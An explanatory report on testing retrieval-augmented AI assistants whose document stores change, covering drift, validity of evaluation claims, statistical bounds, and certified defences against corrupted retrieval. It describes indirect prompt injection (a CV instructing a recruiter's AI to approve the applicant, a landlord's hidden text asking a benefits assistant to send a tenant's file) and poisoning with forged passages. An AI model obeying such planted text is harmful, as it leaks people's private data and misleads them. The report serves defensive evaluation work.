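# Evaluating AI systems whose behavior depends on a changing document store

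## What is tested when the documents can change

Many AI systems fetch documents when they answer a question or carry out a task. A support chatbot searches its company's manuals, an email assistant searches an inbox, and a chatbot with web search reads the pages it finds. The collection a system draws on is its document store, which can be an indexed set of files, an inbox, a saved memory or the open web. Developers and buyers usually test a system before release, using the documents available at the time. People later add, correct and delete documents, which can change the system's behavior even if the model stays the same. How far the earlier test results still apply matters to the organization that runs the system, to the people who depend on its answers, and in conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used.

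### From question to answer

The dominant design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives retrieved documents along with the question and uses both to answer. *LiveVectorLake* (2026), a paper on document stores that keep their old versions, credits Lewis and colleagues with formalizing the method.

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, describe how such a system works in two phases. Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into short passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. These vectors form the search index. In the second phase, the same embedding model turns a question into a vector, and the retriever, the component that picks which documents the language model receives, finds the k chunks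 whose vectors lie closest, where k is a small number the developer sets. The software puts those chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer. In an agent, a system that can act as well as answer, the output may be a command to another program, such as one that sends an email.

Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant of this kind. The assistant can read a rules database of regulations, payment rates and office guidance, read an inbox of messages from claimants, employers and landlords, and send replies. A claimant writes that she has found a part-time job and asks whether her housing support will change. With k set to three, the retriever picks the passage on the earnings limit, a guidance note on irregular hours, and a January email in which she stated her rent. The model drafts a reply from these, and the assistant sends it.

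Kim and colleagues put the process into a formula, which in simplified form reads

y = G(q, R(q, C)).

Here q is the question, C the document store, R the retriever, G the language model and y the answer. The retriever's settings are chunk size, k and the embedding model, and the language model's are its version and degree of randomness. C is an argument of this function, just as q is, so y may change even if only C changes.

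A change to the documents can make a reply wrong without altering the passage that holds the answer, because the system retrieves only k chunks. Suppose k is three and the office adds a leaflet on part-time work, worded much like the claimant's question. If the leaflet displaces the passage on the earnings limit from the top three, the model answers without that passage and gets the reply wrong, even though the correct, current rule is still in the database.

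A test examines the model, its settings and one state of the documents together. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, call this combination a deployed snapshot. This report uses snapshot alone to mean the exact contents of a document store and its search index at one moment. The definition includes the index because it can lag behind the documents. *LENS* (2026) describes an index that its makers built on a small collection and kept using after the collection had grown. Until someone rebuilds such an index, a retriever that depends on it cannot find the new documents, so two systems with identical files may differ in what they can retrieve.

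Testing the model alone would miss the effects of the document store, and some official testers already test the whole system. In the glossary for its ARIA evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says that it tests an application, meaning a whole system that it accesses through a software interface. This is the right unit to test, but an outside tester who has only the interface may not know which snapshot of the documents the system was using that day. If the system searches the web, nobody can save a snapshot, and the best a tester can do is keep copies of the pages the system fetched.

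### Kinds of drift

Drift here means any change in the documents, the questions or the system's behavior since testing. Machine-learning researchers define it more narrowly. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines concept drift as a change in the joint probability of inputs X and correct outputs y, written P<sub>t</sub>(X, y) ≠ P<sub>t+1</sub>(X, y). A change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), is usually called virtual or covariate drift, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customer base gradually changes. The benefits office would see covariate drift if many more students began to write in. If parliament raised the earnings limit, the way y depends on X would change, because the same question would have a new right answer.

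A document store complicates this scheme. If only the question counts as input, the new limit changes the right answer to an old input. If the retrieved documents count too, the new limit is a new input, which a model that reads carefully can handle without retraining. This is much of the appeal of RAG, but it works only while the store is current and the retriever finds the right page. Retrievers also go out of date. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives the example of a retriever trained on 2018 data, which learned to place the query "current US president" near documents about whoever held the office then. The paper therefore treats drift as a joint change in queries and relevant documents, not just the addition of new documents.

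Relevance judgments, the human verdicts on which documents answer which question, can change too. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) classifies changes to a search test by what changes (documents, questions or relevance judgments) and how (creation, update or deletion). Changing one component can require changing another. If a tester adds documents without new judgments, nobody can score a system that retrieves them.

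Six kinds of document change matter for the benefits office. The simplest is growth, where new guidance is added and old guidance stays, so the system must pick the same number of chunks, k, from a larger set.

Outdated and replaced rules are trickier than they look. When the earnings limit rises in April, the old page is wrong for a claim that starts in May and right for one backdated to February, so the office cannot just delete it. The two pages may differ by a single number and lie about equally close to the question. *NuggetIndex* (2026) proposes an index for this problem that stores single facts, each with its dates of validity and a status, and filters out whatever is not in force at the time of the query. (A backdated claim would need the filter set to February.)

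Deleting documents changes what counts as a good answer because it removes evidence. The office may clear old emails under its retention rules, or a publisher may withdraw licensed text. Kim and colleagues argue that a system that has lost its evidence should express uncertainty instead of inventing an answer.

Rebuilding the index with longer chunks or a newer embedding model can change a system's answers even when the documents stay the same. Longer chunks split the documents in new places, and a new split may separate a disclaimer from the clause it qualifies. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) groups such changes with updates to the model and the documents, and notes that all of them can alter a product's behavior with no visible change to its code.

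In hostile insertion, someone adds text to the document store to make the system misbehave. The best-known form is indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a retrieved document as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text, from which it predicts the next word fragment, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the two.

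*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source with no authority to direct the agent. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction. An indirect attacker needs only the ability to modify documents or web pages that the system will take in while running, which NIST (2025) calls resource control, and does not need access to the model or the chat window. At the benefits office, an email address is enough. A landlord could write an ordinary letter and add, in white type on a white background, an instruction to send him the tenant's file. He could also attach a forged table of rates. The table contains no instruction, so it is not a prompt injection in this sense, but it may do as much harm.

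The last kind of change comes from AI systems themselves. The assistant's replies become part of the email threads it will later search, so if it misstates the limit in May, it may retrieve that reply as evidence in June. Ning and Li point to agents that do this by design, storing their experience and retrieving it later. Claimants and employers may also write their letters with a chatbot.

Who decides on each change depends on the kind of store.

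| Change | Rules database | Inbox | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | The office | Anyone who writes in | Site owners and their users |
| Outdated or replaced text | The office, after the lawmaker acts | Senders, by writing again | Site owners |
| Deletion | The office | The office | Site owners |
| Rebuilt index | The office or its supplier | The office or its supplier | The search provider |
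| Hostile insertion | The office, if only staff can add files | Anyone with the address | Anyone who can publish or comment |
| AI-written text | The office | The office for its own replies only | Site owners and their users |

A website can carry text from people other than its operator. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text from the operator, text from outside contributors whose material the site hosts, such as job postings, and comments from users. The benefits office has no authority over any of these people. It could restrict its assistant to a list of approved sites, but it still could not control what appears on them next week.

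### What makes a test valid

A test is useful if it is valid. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes validity as the extent to which an evaluation reflects what people care about. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates two aspects of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity is whether its results carry over to real conditions. If lawyers wrote all the benefits office's test questions, the test could lack construct validity, because the score might reflect skill with legal phrasing more than help to claimants. If the office tested with March's rules and claimants write in October, external validity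 is in doubt because the rules may have changed.

Reference answers also become outdated, so rerunning the old test is not enough. After the April change, an answer key from March still lists the old limit as correct, so the new limit would count as an error and an assistant with an outdated database would score higher than one with a current database.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) follows a tradition in psychological testing that treats validity as a property of the claim someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. In the paper's notation, M ∧ A → I, a measurement M together with assumptions A supports an inference I. The same measurement can support one claim and fail to support another. Even an inference from a test sample to similar cases needs assumptions, including that all the cases come from one unchanging distribution. A changing document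 store calls that assumption into question. Wider claims need more assumptions and more evidence for them.

Getting from a score to a decision usually takes several such steps. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists generalizing to further cases, reading the result as a capability, extending it to new tasks, and transferring it to another system or site. Each step needs its own evidence, and good evidence for the first and last steps does not guarantee that they connect. Testers have little settled practice to follow. In an early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge."

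### Four claims a tester can make

Suppose the benefits office tested its assistant on March 3 with 500 questions, and 470 replies were correct. The office could make four different claims in its report.

An evaluation could make a claim about the tested snapshot, for example, that with this model, these settings and the documents of March 3, the assistant answers about 94% of questions like those tested correctly. A large enough sample of realistic questions, repeated runs (since the same question can get different answers) and a saved copy of the snapshot would support this claim. Because the claim covers only that snapshot, it remains true after the documents change.

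Most readers want a claim about future snapshots under stated conditions, for example that accuracy will stay above 90% for a year provided the rules change no faster than before and the index is never more than a day behind. Evaluators can support such a claim with tests on several snapshots that differ in the ways the conditions allow, and with evidence that the conditions still hold. Thomas and colleagues advise evaluators to document the range in which an evaluation holds, and suggest describing it by question type, user group and topic, among other dimensions. For a system with a document store, the description should also cover how the documents may change and who may write to them.

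The office might go further and claim that the assistant will never send a claimant's file to a third party, whatever an email contains. No number of test emails can establish this, because an attacker can always write another one. The office would instead have to argue from the system's design and check that the software follows it. David C recommends safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do, and cites the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Claims of this kind suit forbidden actions much better than correct answers, since a safeguard on sending email cannot correct a reply based on a false rate in the rules database.

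Lastly, the office can claim that it reruns an updated test after every rule change, a practice known as continuous evaluation, and withdraws the assistant if the score falls below 90%. Dated records of tests, failures and withdrawals would support this claim, ideally checked by someone outside the office. The claim can remain true as documents are added because it is about the office's process. For the same reason, a claimant who reads it in October learns that somebody is checking the assistant, but not how often it is wrong.

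## Statistical theory: how far a test result carries over to new documents

One good test can support a claim about the snapshot of March 3. To see what that test implies for October's documents, it helps to write down the quantity that it estimates. Let L(q, D) be the loss when the assistant answers question q from document store D: 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable reply. (If repeated runs differ, L is the share of runs that fail.) The failure rate is the average loss over questions,

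R(D) = E<sub>q</sub>[L(q, D)],

where E<sub>q</sub> means the average over the mix of questions that people actually send in. R stands for risk here, not for the retriever as in the earlier formula. The office has estimated R for March's store, D, and wants to know it for October's, D′.

### What a sample shows about one snapshot

Suppose the office worries most about telling a claimant who qualifies for support that she does not. It picks 300 questions at random from its mail, and caseworkers check the replies and find no such failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n tests without a failure would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At 95% confidence, the office can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit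 on the failure rate is about 1%.

Engineers use the same expression to argue that software is reliable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that demands on a system arrive at random according to an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of demand occurs in use. If the office's staff made up the questions, the 1% limit applies to the staff's mix of questions and not to the claimants'. If they took 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, they may have little more than 30 independent tests, for which the limit is about 10%.

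When a sample contains failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives exact limits on the failure rate. For the office's general test, with 30 wrong replies out of 500, the interval runs from about 4% to 8.5%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this interval to language models and notes that it is weak for rare failures, because a sample with no failures gives a lower limit of zero however many questions it contains. Ruling out rare failures also takes a large sample. The office would need 30,000 tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000.

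A larger sample would narrow these limits for March and leave October's failure rate just as open as before.

### The carry-over bound

A simple argument connects the two stores. Keep the model, its settings and the mix of questions the same, and replace D with D′. The change in the failure rate is the average of the changes for individual questions:

R(D′) − R(D) = E<sub>q</sub>[L(q, D′) − L(q, D)].

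Now separate the questions for which the retriever returns exactly the same text, in the same order, from both stores. For these, the model receives an identical prompt, so every possible reply is as likely as it was before and the expected loss is the same. They add nothing to the change. For any other question the loss was between 0 and 1 before and is between 0 and 1 now, so it can have moved by at most 1. If c is the share of questions whose retrieved text changed, then

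|R(D′) − R(D)| ≤ c.

So if the office measured a failure rate of at most 1% in March, and 5% of questions now retrieve something different, the new rate is at most 6%. The rate would reach 6% only if every affected question now failed and none of them had failed before.

The office can measure c without grading any replies. It replays logged questions through the retriever, once with each snapshot, and counts the questions for which the results differ. If 500 out of 10,000 differ, c is 5%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. This requires a saved copy of the old snapshot and its index. If an agent searches several times before it answers, a question counts as different when any of those searches returns different results.

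The correct answers also have to stay the same. If parliament raises the earnings limit and nobody updates the rules database, the retriever returns the same page as before, c is zero, and replies that were correct in March are now wrong. The office therefore has to include in c every question whose correct answer has changed. Comparing snapshots won't find these questions, so somebody has to track changes in the law.

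The argument also implies that retesting is best focused on the affected questions. Let r be the failure rate among these questions with the new documents. Then R(D′) ≤ R(D) + c·r, since the unaffected questions add no more to the overall failure rate than they did in March. If caseworkers check 100 randomly chosen affected questions and find no failures, r is at most 3%, and the limit falls from 6% to 1% + 5% × 3% = 1.15%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is 90%. A fresh test on questions of all kinds would need about 260 results with no failures to get a limit that low.

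The bound becomes useless as c approaches 100%, and c can grow quickly because one new chunk is enough to count a question as affected. If each retrieved chunk independently had a 10% chance of changing, 27% of questions would be affected when k is three and 57% when k is eight. In a large and growing index, every question may be affected. When Ning and Li expanded their index sevenfold, no question kept the same eight documents. The bound would therefore have allowed any failure rate, but the share of exactly matching answers changed by only 1.5 points.

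Statisticians know a more general form of this result. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on language models that call other programs, gives it as

new risk ≤ old risk + TV(P, Q),

for any loss between 0 and 1. P and Q are the distributions of cases at calibration and in use, and TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If a case consists of a question, its retrieved text and its correct answer, and 95% of questions keep all of these, the distance is at most 5%, which gives the carry-over bound again. The paper adds that the inequality is not a certificate for shifted data, because it leaves open how large the distance is. Estimating it directly is hopeless for something like office email. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical without the formulas for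 both distributions. Replaying the same questions against two saved snapshots gets around the difficulty, since it yields an upper limit on the distance without any model of the text.

### Conformal bounds and exchangeability

So far the assistant's settings have stayed fixed. Conformal methods use test results to choose how cautious a system should be. Suppose the assistant gives each draft a confidence score and passes drafts below some threshold to a caseworker. Count a loss of 1 when it sends a wrong reply and 0 otherwise, so that raising the threshold can never increase the loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing the threshold from n graded cases. For losses of at most 1, pick the lowest threshold at which

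(n/(n + 1)) · R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂ is the average loss on the graded cases and α is the target. The expected loss on the next case is then no more than α.

The idea of the proof is to add the next case to the n graded ones and assume it has the worst possible loss, 1. The left-hand side of the rule is then the average loss over all n + 1 cases, so the actual average is at most α whatever the next case's loss turns out to be. If the next case is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, its expected loss is also at most α.

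"Equally likely to be any one" relies on the assumption that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. A batch of 300 March cases followed by one from October generally is not, because the October case comes with documents that none of the March cases could have had.

Even when the assumption holds, the conformal guarantee is only an average over all the samples the office might have drawn, including unlucky ones that lead to a threshold that is too low. This is why, with 300 graded cases and a target of 1%, the conformal rule allows two wrong replies, since (2 + 1)/301 is just under 1%, whereas the 3/n rule allows none. An office that wants confidence in the threshold it actually has must accept a higher limit. In an example from *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026),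 100 labelled questions and an average target of 10% give a limit of 17.5% at 98.75% confidence.

Several 2026 papers measured what happens when exchangeability fails. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) divided simulated data into calibration and test sets in two ways. The certified rules were allowed to exceed their error budget in up to 10% of trials. With random splits, they exceeded it in at most 1% of trials. When each group of data was placed entirely in one set, the same rules on the same data exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials. The mathematics was sound in both cases, but the group splits violated its assumption of exchangeability.

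In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calibrated a threshold for language models on one dataset and applied it to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. In all of these cases, the model's error rate without filtering was already above the target. Kotte shows that if the unfiltered error rate is μ and the target is α, any method that meets the target must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all questions. With 6% wrong replies and a target of 1%, the benefits office would have to pass at least 5% of its questions to caseworkers. If a rule change pushed the error rate to 20%, it would have to pass on at least 19%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a method that removes doubtful claims from replies. Filters calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 were not reliable for claims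 written by smaller models.

How much of the guarantee survives a given shift? Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, answer this for conformal prediction, the older method from which risk control developed. It outputs a set of candidate answers that should contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. They prove that the shortfall from 90% is at most

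Σ w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub> / (1 + Σ w<sub>i</sub>).

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after old case i and the new case are swapped, and w<sub>i</sub> is a weight between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance. Giving recent cases more weight helps when drift is gradual. On records of Australian electricity use, the standard method fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch, while the weighted method roughly met it. For the benefits office, weighting would suit slow changes in how claimants phrase things. It would help much less when the earnings limit changes, because every graded case about the limit would go out of date at once.

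### C-RAG: certified risks for retrieval

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies these methods to retrieval-augmented generation. The threshold rule above needs a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Retrieval settings do not meet this condition, because an additional document may inform the model or mislead it. *C-RAG* instead computes a separate limit for each configuration, which specifies how many examples to retrieve, how many answers to generate and how different those answers must be. The limit depends on the average loss over the calibration cases, the number of cases, and the permitted chance of error. A second result takes a target and returns the configurations that meet it, with a correction for having tried many.

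They tested this with the model Llama-2-7b, four retrievers and a knowledge base of more than 6 million documents. On four text-generation datasets, the losses on random test samples stayed below the certified limits, though often only slightly below. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference text. A reply with one wrong digit in a payment rate would have a low loss, because it overlaps almost perfectly with the correct reply. The office would therefore need its own loss function, which the theory allows as long as its values stay between 0 and 1.

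Kang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that retrieval lowers the certified risk with high probability, and that a larger knowledge base helps. This need not contradict the case of the leaflet that pushes out the right passage, because the proof assumes that the stored examples have correct answers and that the retriever finds matches better than chance. A database that still holds last year's rates does not meet the first condition.

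Their basic limits assume that calibration cases and later cases come from the same distribution. An extension drops this assumption and requires a cap, ρ, on the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common; its square is one minus the sum of √(p·q) over all possible cases, where p and q are a case's probabilities before and after the shift. With unlimited calibration data, the limit is

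R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)·√V,

where R is the old risk and V the variance of the loss. Real samples add further terms for sampling error.

Kang and colleagues produced shifts in their experiments by giving some test samples more weight than others. The limits rose with ρ and remained informative up to about 0.2. The knowledge base stayed the same throughout, so the experiments tested changing questions but not changing documents. The theorem can cover changing documents if the retrieved text counts as part of each case, but in the office example this makes the limit much looser. If 5% of the office's questions now come with text that never appeared before, the sum of √(p·q) is 0.95, so ρ² is 0.05 and ρ is about 0.22, which is above the range where the experiments gave informative limits. With an old risk of 1%, the formula gives a limit of 16.6%, compared with 6% from the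 carry-over bound. Adding the sampling terms for 300 clean tests raises the formula's limit above 40%.

The gap arises because the theorem has to hold for every shift of that size, including one that makes the questions the assistant already gets wrong more likely. The carry-over bound also uses the fact that 95% of questions kept their text and their right answers. An organization that can replay its questions against both snapshots should use that information. C-RAG's extension is for cases where the mix of questions shifts too and someone can justify a value for ρ, but the paper gives no way to find that value for a store that has not changed yet.

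### What a forecast needs

All of these results need outside information about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy on new data from unlabelled inputs without assuming something about how the data changed. The original data and the new inputs can be consistent with two different error rates, so a method that is right for one kind of shift will be wrong for the other.

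*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the effects of such changes on systems that answer some requests and decline others. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, an unadjusted system was right on only 75% of the requests it accepted. Reweighting the calibration data by the exact new proportions restored this to 93.5%, but the system then accepted fewer than half of all requests. When the correct outcomes changed but the inputs stayed the same, reweighting could not help, because only newly labelled cases could reveal the change. For the benefits office, reweighting can address a wave of student claimants, but a new earnings limit that has not reached the database requires new labels.

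An office that wants to make a claim in March about October therefore has to add an assumption, and the most direct one is a cap on turnover. If the office can promise that no quarterly update will affect more than 5% of questions, the carry-over bound gives at most 11% after two updates and 21% after four, because the changes add up in the worst case. The office can check the promise at each update by replaying questions. Comparing directly with March's snapshot will often give a smaller total, since several updates may affect the same questions.

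*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) suggests another approach, which assumes that whole environments are exchangeable. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one electrode in a brain-chemistry study. Suppose the office treats each snapshot as an environment and tests 19 of them with the same number of questions each. If those 19 and the next one are exchangeable, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest measured failure rate, so the chance that the next is worse than all the others is at most 5%. The office needs 19 snapshots for this, and asking ten thousand questions on a single snapshot would not replace them. The assumption is also hard to defend when documents accumulate. Nineteen weekly snapshots from one spring may all contain the same earnings limit, and none of them is much like a snapshot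 taken after the limit changes. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends this work to predictions made after a little data from the new environment has arrived. The office would get that data by grading some replies after each update.

Dubey and Huo certify each configuration afresh instead of forecasting across changes. They treat the document collection as part of the configuration, so any change to it requires newly labelled questions, chosen after the new configuration is settled. They also require one error budget for the whole series of certificates. If the office issued twelve monthly certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 46% if the errors were independent. Dividing 5% among the twelve keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of clean tests needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 546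 a month. Their method, which also includes a sequential alarm for use between certificates, covers only systems that choose from a fixed list of answers, but the rule of sharing one error budget also applies to free-text assistants.

### Are such bounds too loose to use?

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) describes the classic bounds for shifted data as "typically vacuous in practice". The carry-over bound for a fast-growing index is vacuous, mainly because it counts all changes in the text, most of which make no difference to the reply. Barber and colleagues prove a sharper version of their result that compares only the errors before and after the change, which can be much closer together than the raw data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov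 distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, and gives an example in which the older bound is vacuous but the new one still supports 90% coverage.

For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the total variation distance between the old losses and the new ones equals the change in the failure rate. A bound that used this distance would be perfectly tight, but to compute it the office would have to run the test again, grading replies based on the new documents.

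The better defence of these bounds is that they make the missing assumption visible, which Rosenfeld and Garg show can be useful. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new, unlabelled data. They then assume that the original's error rises from old data to new by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Under this assumption they get limits on the error that held in nearly every image-classification test they ran, and that stayed informative even when accuracy had fallen by as much as 70%. The method does not apply directly to an assistant that writes letters, because it was built for classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, but evaluators of such an assistant can still state one assumption and test it.

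For a document store, the corresponding assumption concerns how often new text spoils a reply. If each question gets a consistent reply and its right answer stays the same, the change in the failure rate is

R(D′) − R(D) = c·(h − g),

where h is the share of affected questions that went from right to wrong and g the share that went from wrong to right. The carry-over bound sets h to 1 and g to 0. Experience with past updates might justify something far milder. If earlier updates had spoiled a net one in ten of the replies they affected, the office could forecast 1% + 5% × 10% = 1.5%, and anyone who doubted the figure would know which number to dispute.

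That estimate would come from ordinary edits, though. Someone who plants a document chooses its wording for the effect it will have, so h may be close to 1 for the questions the document reaches. The office would be wise to plan for 6%.

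## Guarantees meant to hold whatever the documents say

A test on ordinary mail gives almost no weight to the letters an attacker would write. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains wording that would make the assistant send out a claimant's file. A random sample of 300 letters would miss that wording 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it once can use it in every letter.

Random replacement of retrieved text mostly removes evidence, while a deliberate edit supplies a wrong answer for the model to repeat. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), randomly replacing retrieved chunks made answers gradually worse. The average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.55 to 0.44 as the noise level rose from 10% to 30%. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, instead put fluent falsehoods into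 the retrieved passages. The system, a compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, gave the intended wrong answer 0.4% of the time with no altered passage, 35.7% with one and 72.0% with three. The two studies used different systems and scores, so their numbers are not directly comparable, and a larger model might do better than the one Fasolino tested.

Testing a defense against known attacks helps only in part, because attackers who adapt to the defense often beat it even after it has passed a fixed set of tests. A guarantee therefore has to limit how many hostile passages reach the model, or what the system can do after reading them, rather than how the attacker words them.

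### Answers that withstand a few forged passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, the first defense to limit the number of hostile passages and prove something about free-text answers. For a single question, they define robustness as

τ = min M(y′, a).

Here a is the correct answer and M scores a reply, in the simplest case as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The minimum runs over every reply y′ the system could give after an attacker adds at most k′ passages, with any content and at any rank, to the k that the retriever returns. The attacker may know the model, the defense and the question. If τ is 1, no such attack can make the reply wrong.

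Ordinary RAG puts all the passages into one prompt, where a hostile passage can affect how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG queries the model separately with each passage or small group of passages, using the same question each time, then combines the answers by a rule that caps each answer's influence.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, the system takes a majority vote over the model's answers from each passage. Suppose the benefits assistant retrieves ten passages to decide whether a claimant who works 12 hours a week keeps her housing support. The model answers "yes" from the passages ranked 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10, and "no" from those ranked 3 and 9. From passage 6 it answers that it does not know, which is not counted. "Yes" wins by 7 to 2. If an attacker adds k′ forged passages, they replace the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, and in the worst case the model answers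 "no" from every forged passage. "Yes" is certain to win if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than k′.

| Forged passages (k′) | Genuine passages left | Yes | No | Lead | Is yes certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No, it could lose by 5 to 4 |

The content of the forged passages doesn't affect this count, because the model never reads them together with the genuine ones. An attacker who can edit genuine passages does more damage, since changing a yes to a no moves a vote from one side to the other. In the example, yes would still win 5 to 4 after two edits, but could lose after three. A landlord can only add letters to the inbox, but someone with write access to the rules database could edit the rules.

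Free-text replies need another rule because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answer generated from each passage, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then writes the final reply from these keywords without seeing any passage. In the short-answer tests, the threshold was a fifth of the number of passages that yielded an answer, capped at three. With ten such passages, a keyword must appear in two answers, so a single forged passage cannot introduce a keyword that no other answer contains. It can still push a keyword found in only one genuine answer over the threshold. The certification procedure therefore generates a reply for every combination of these borderline keywords and takes the worst score.

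Another version has the model predict each word fragment of its reply from each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so k′ forged passages can shift any fragment's total by at most k′. For long replies, if the top two totals are too close, the system uses the fragment the model would have predicted without any documents.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on samples of 100 questions, with ten passages from Google Search for each, and allowed for one forged passage. They could certify correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and to 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. The system with the 38% result answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. This leaves 33% of questions that it answered correctly without an attack, but for which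 the procedure could not rule out an attack that would make it wrong. Because the sample had only 100 questions, the 95% interval around 38% runs from about 28% to 48%.

RobustRAG reduced accuracy more for long replies. Biographies written with the model Mistral-7B scored 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 64.8 with keywords, which lose much of the detail, and 71.2 with the better of two fragment-by-fragment settings. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question. When five of the ten passages were hostile, certified accuracy fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues argue that no method that uses only the passages could avoid this, because a person with the same ten passages could not tell which half to believe.

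Each certificate also applies to only one snapshot of the document store. For each test question, the procedure takes the genuine passages and the correct answer as given, and proves that adding up to k′ hostile passages would not matter. If the earnings limit rises and the office adds one new page while nine old ones remain, the old pages outvote it. RobustRAG gives a correct new page no more influence than a forged one, so the vote that protects the office from forged pages also makes it slower to respond when the law changes.

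Many of the office's questions do not suit voting. The earnings limit may appear on a single authoritative page, and the claimant's rent in a single email, so there is no majority to protect the right answer. Neither passage alone can support a reply that needs both facts. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts. The method also assumes the cap on hostile passages without enforcing it, so a landlord could exceed it by sending twenty letters. The office could tell the retriever to return at most one passage per sender, but someone with several addresses could get around that.

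*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of the detail that RobustRAG loses. It also gets a separate answer from each document. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, then compares every pair of answers. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents, and gives those documents in full to the language model. With twenty documents there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

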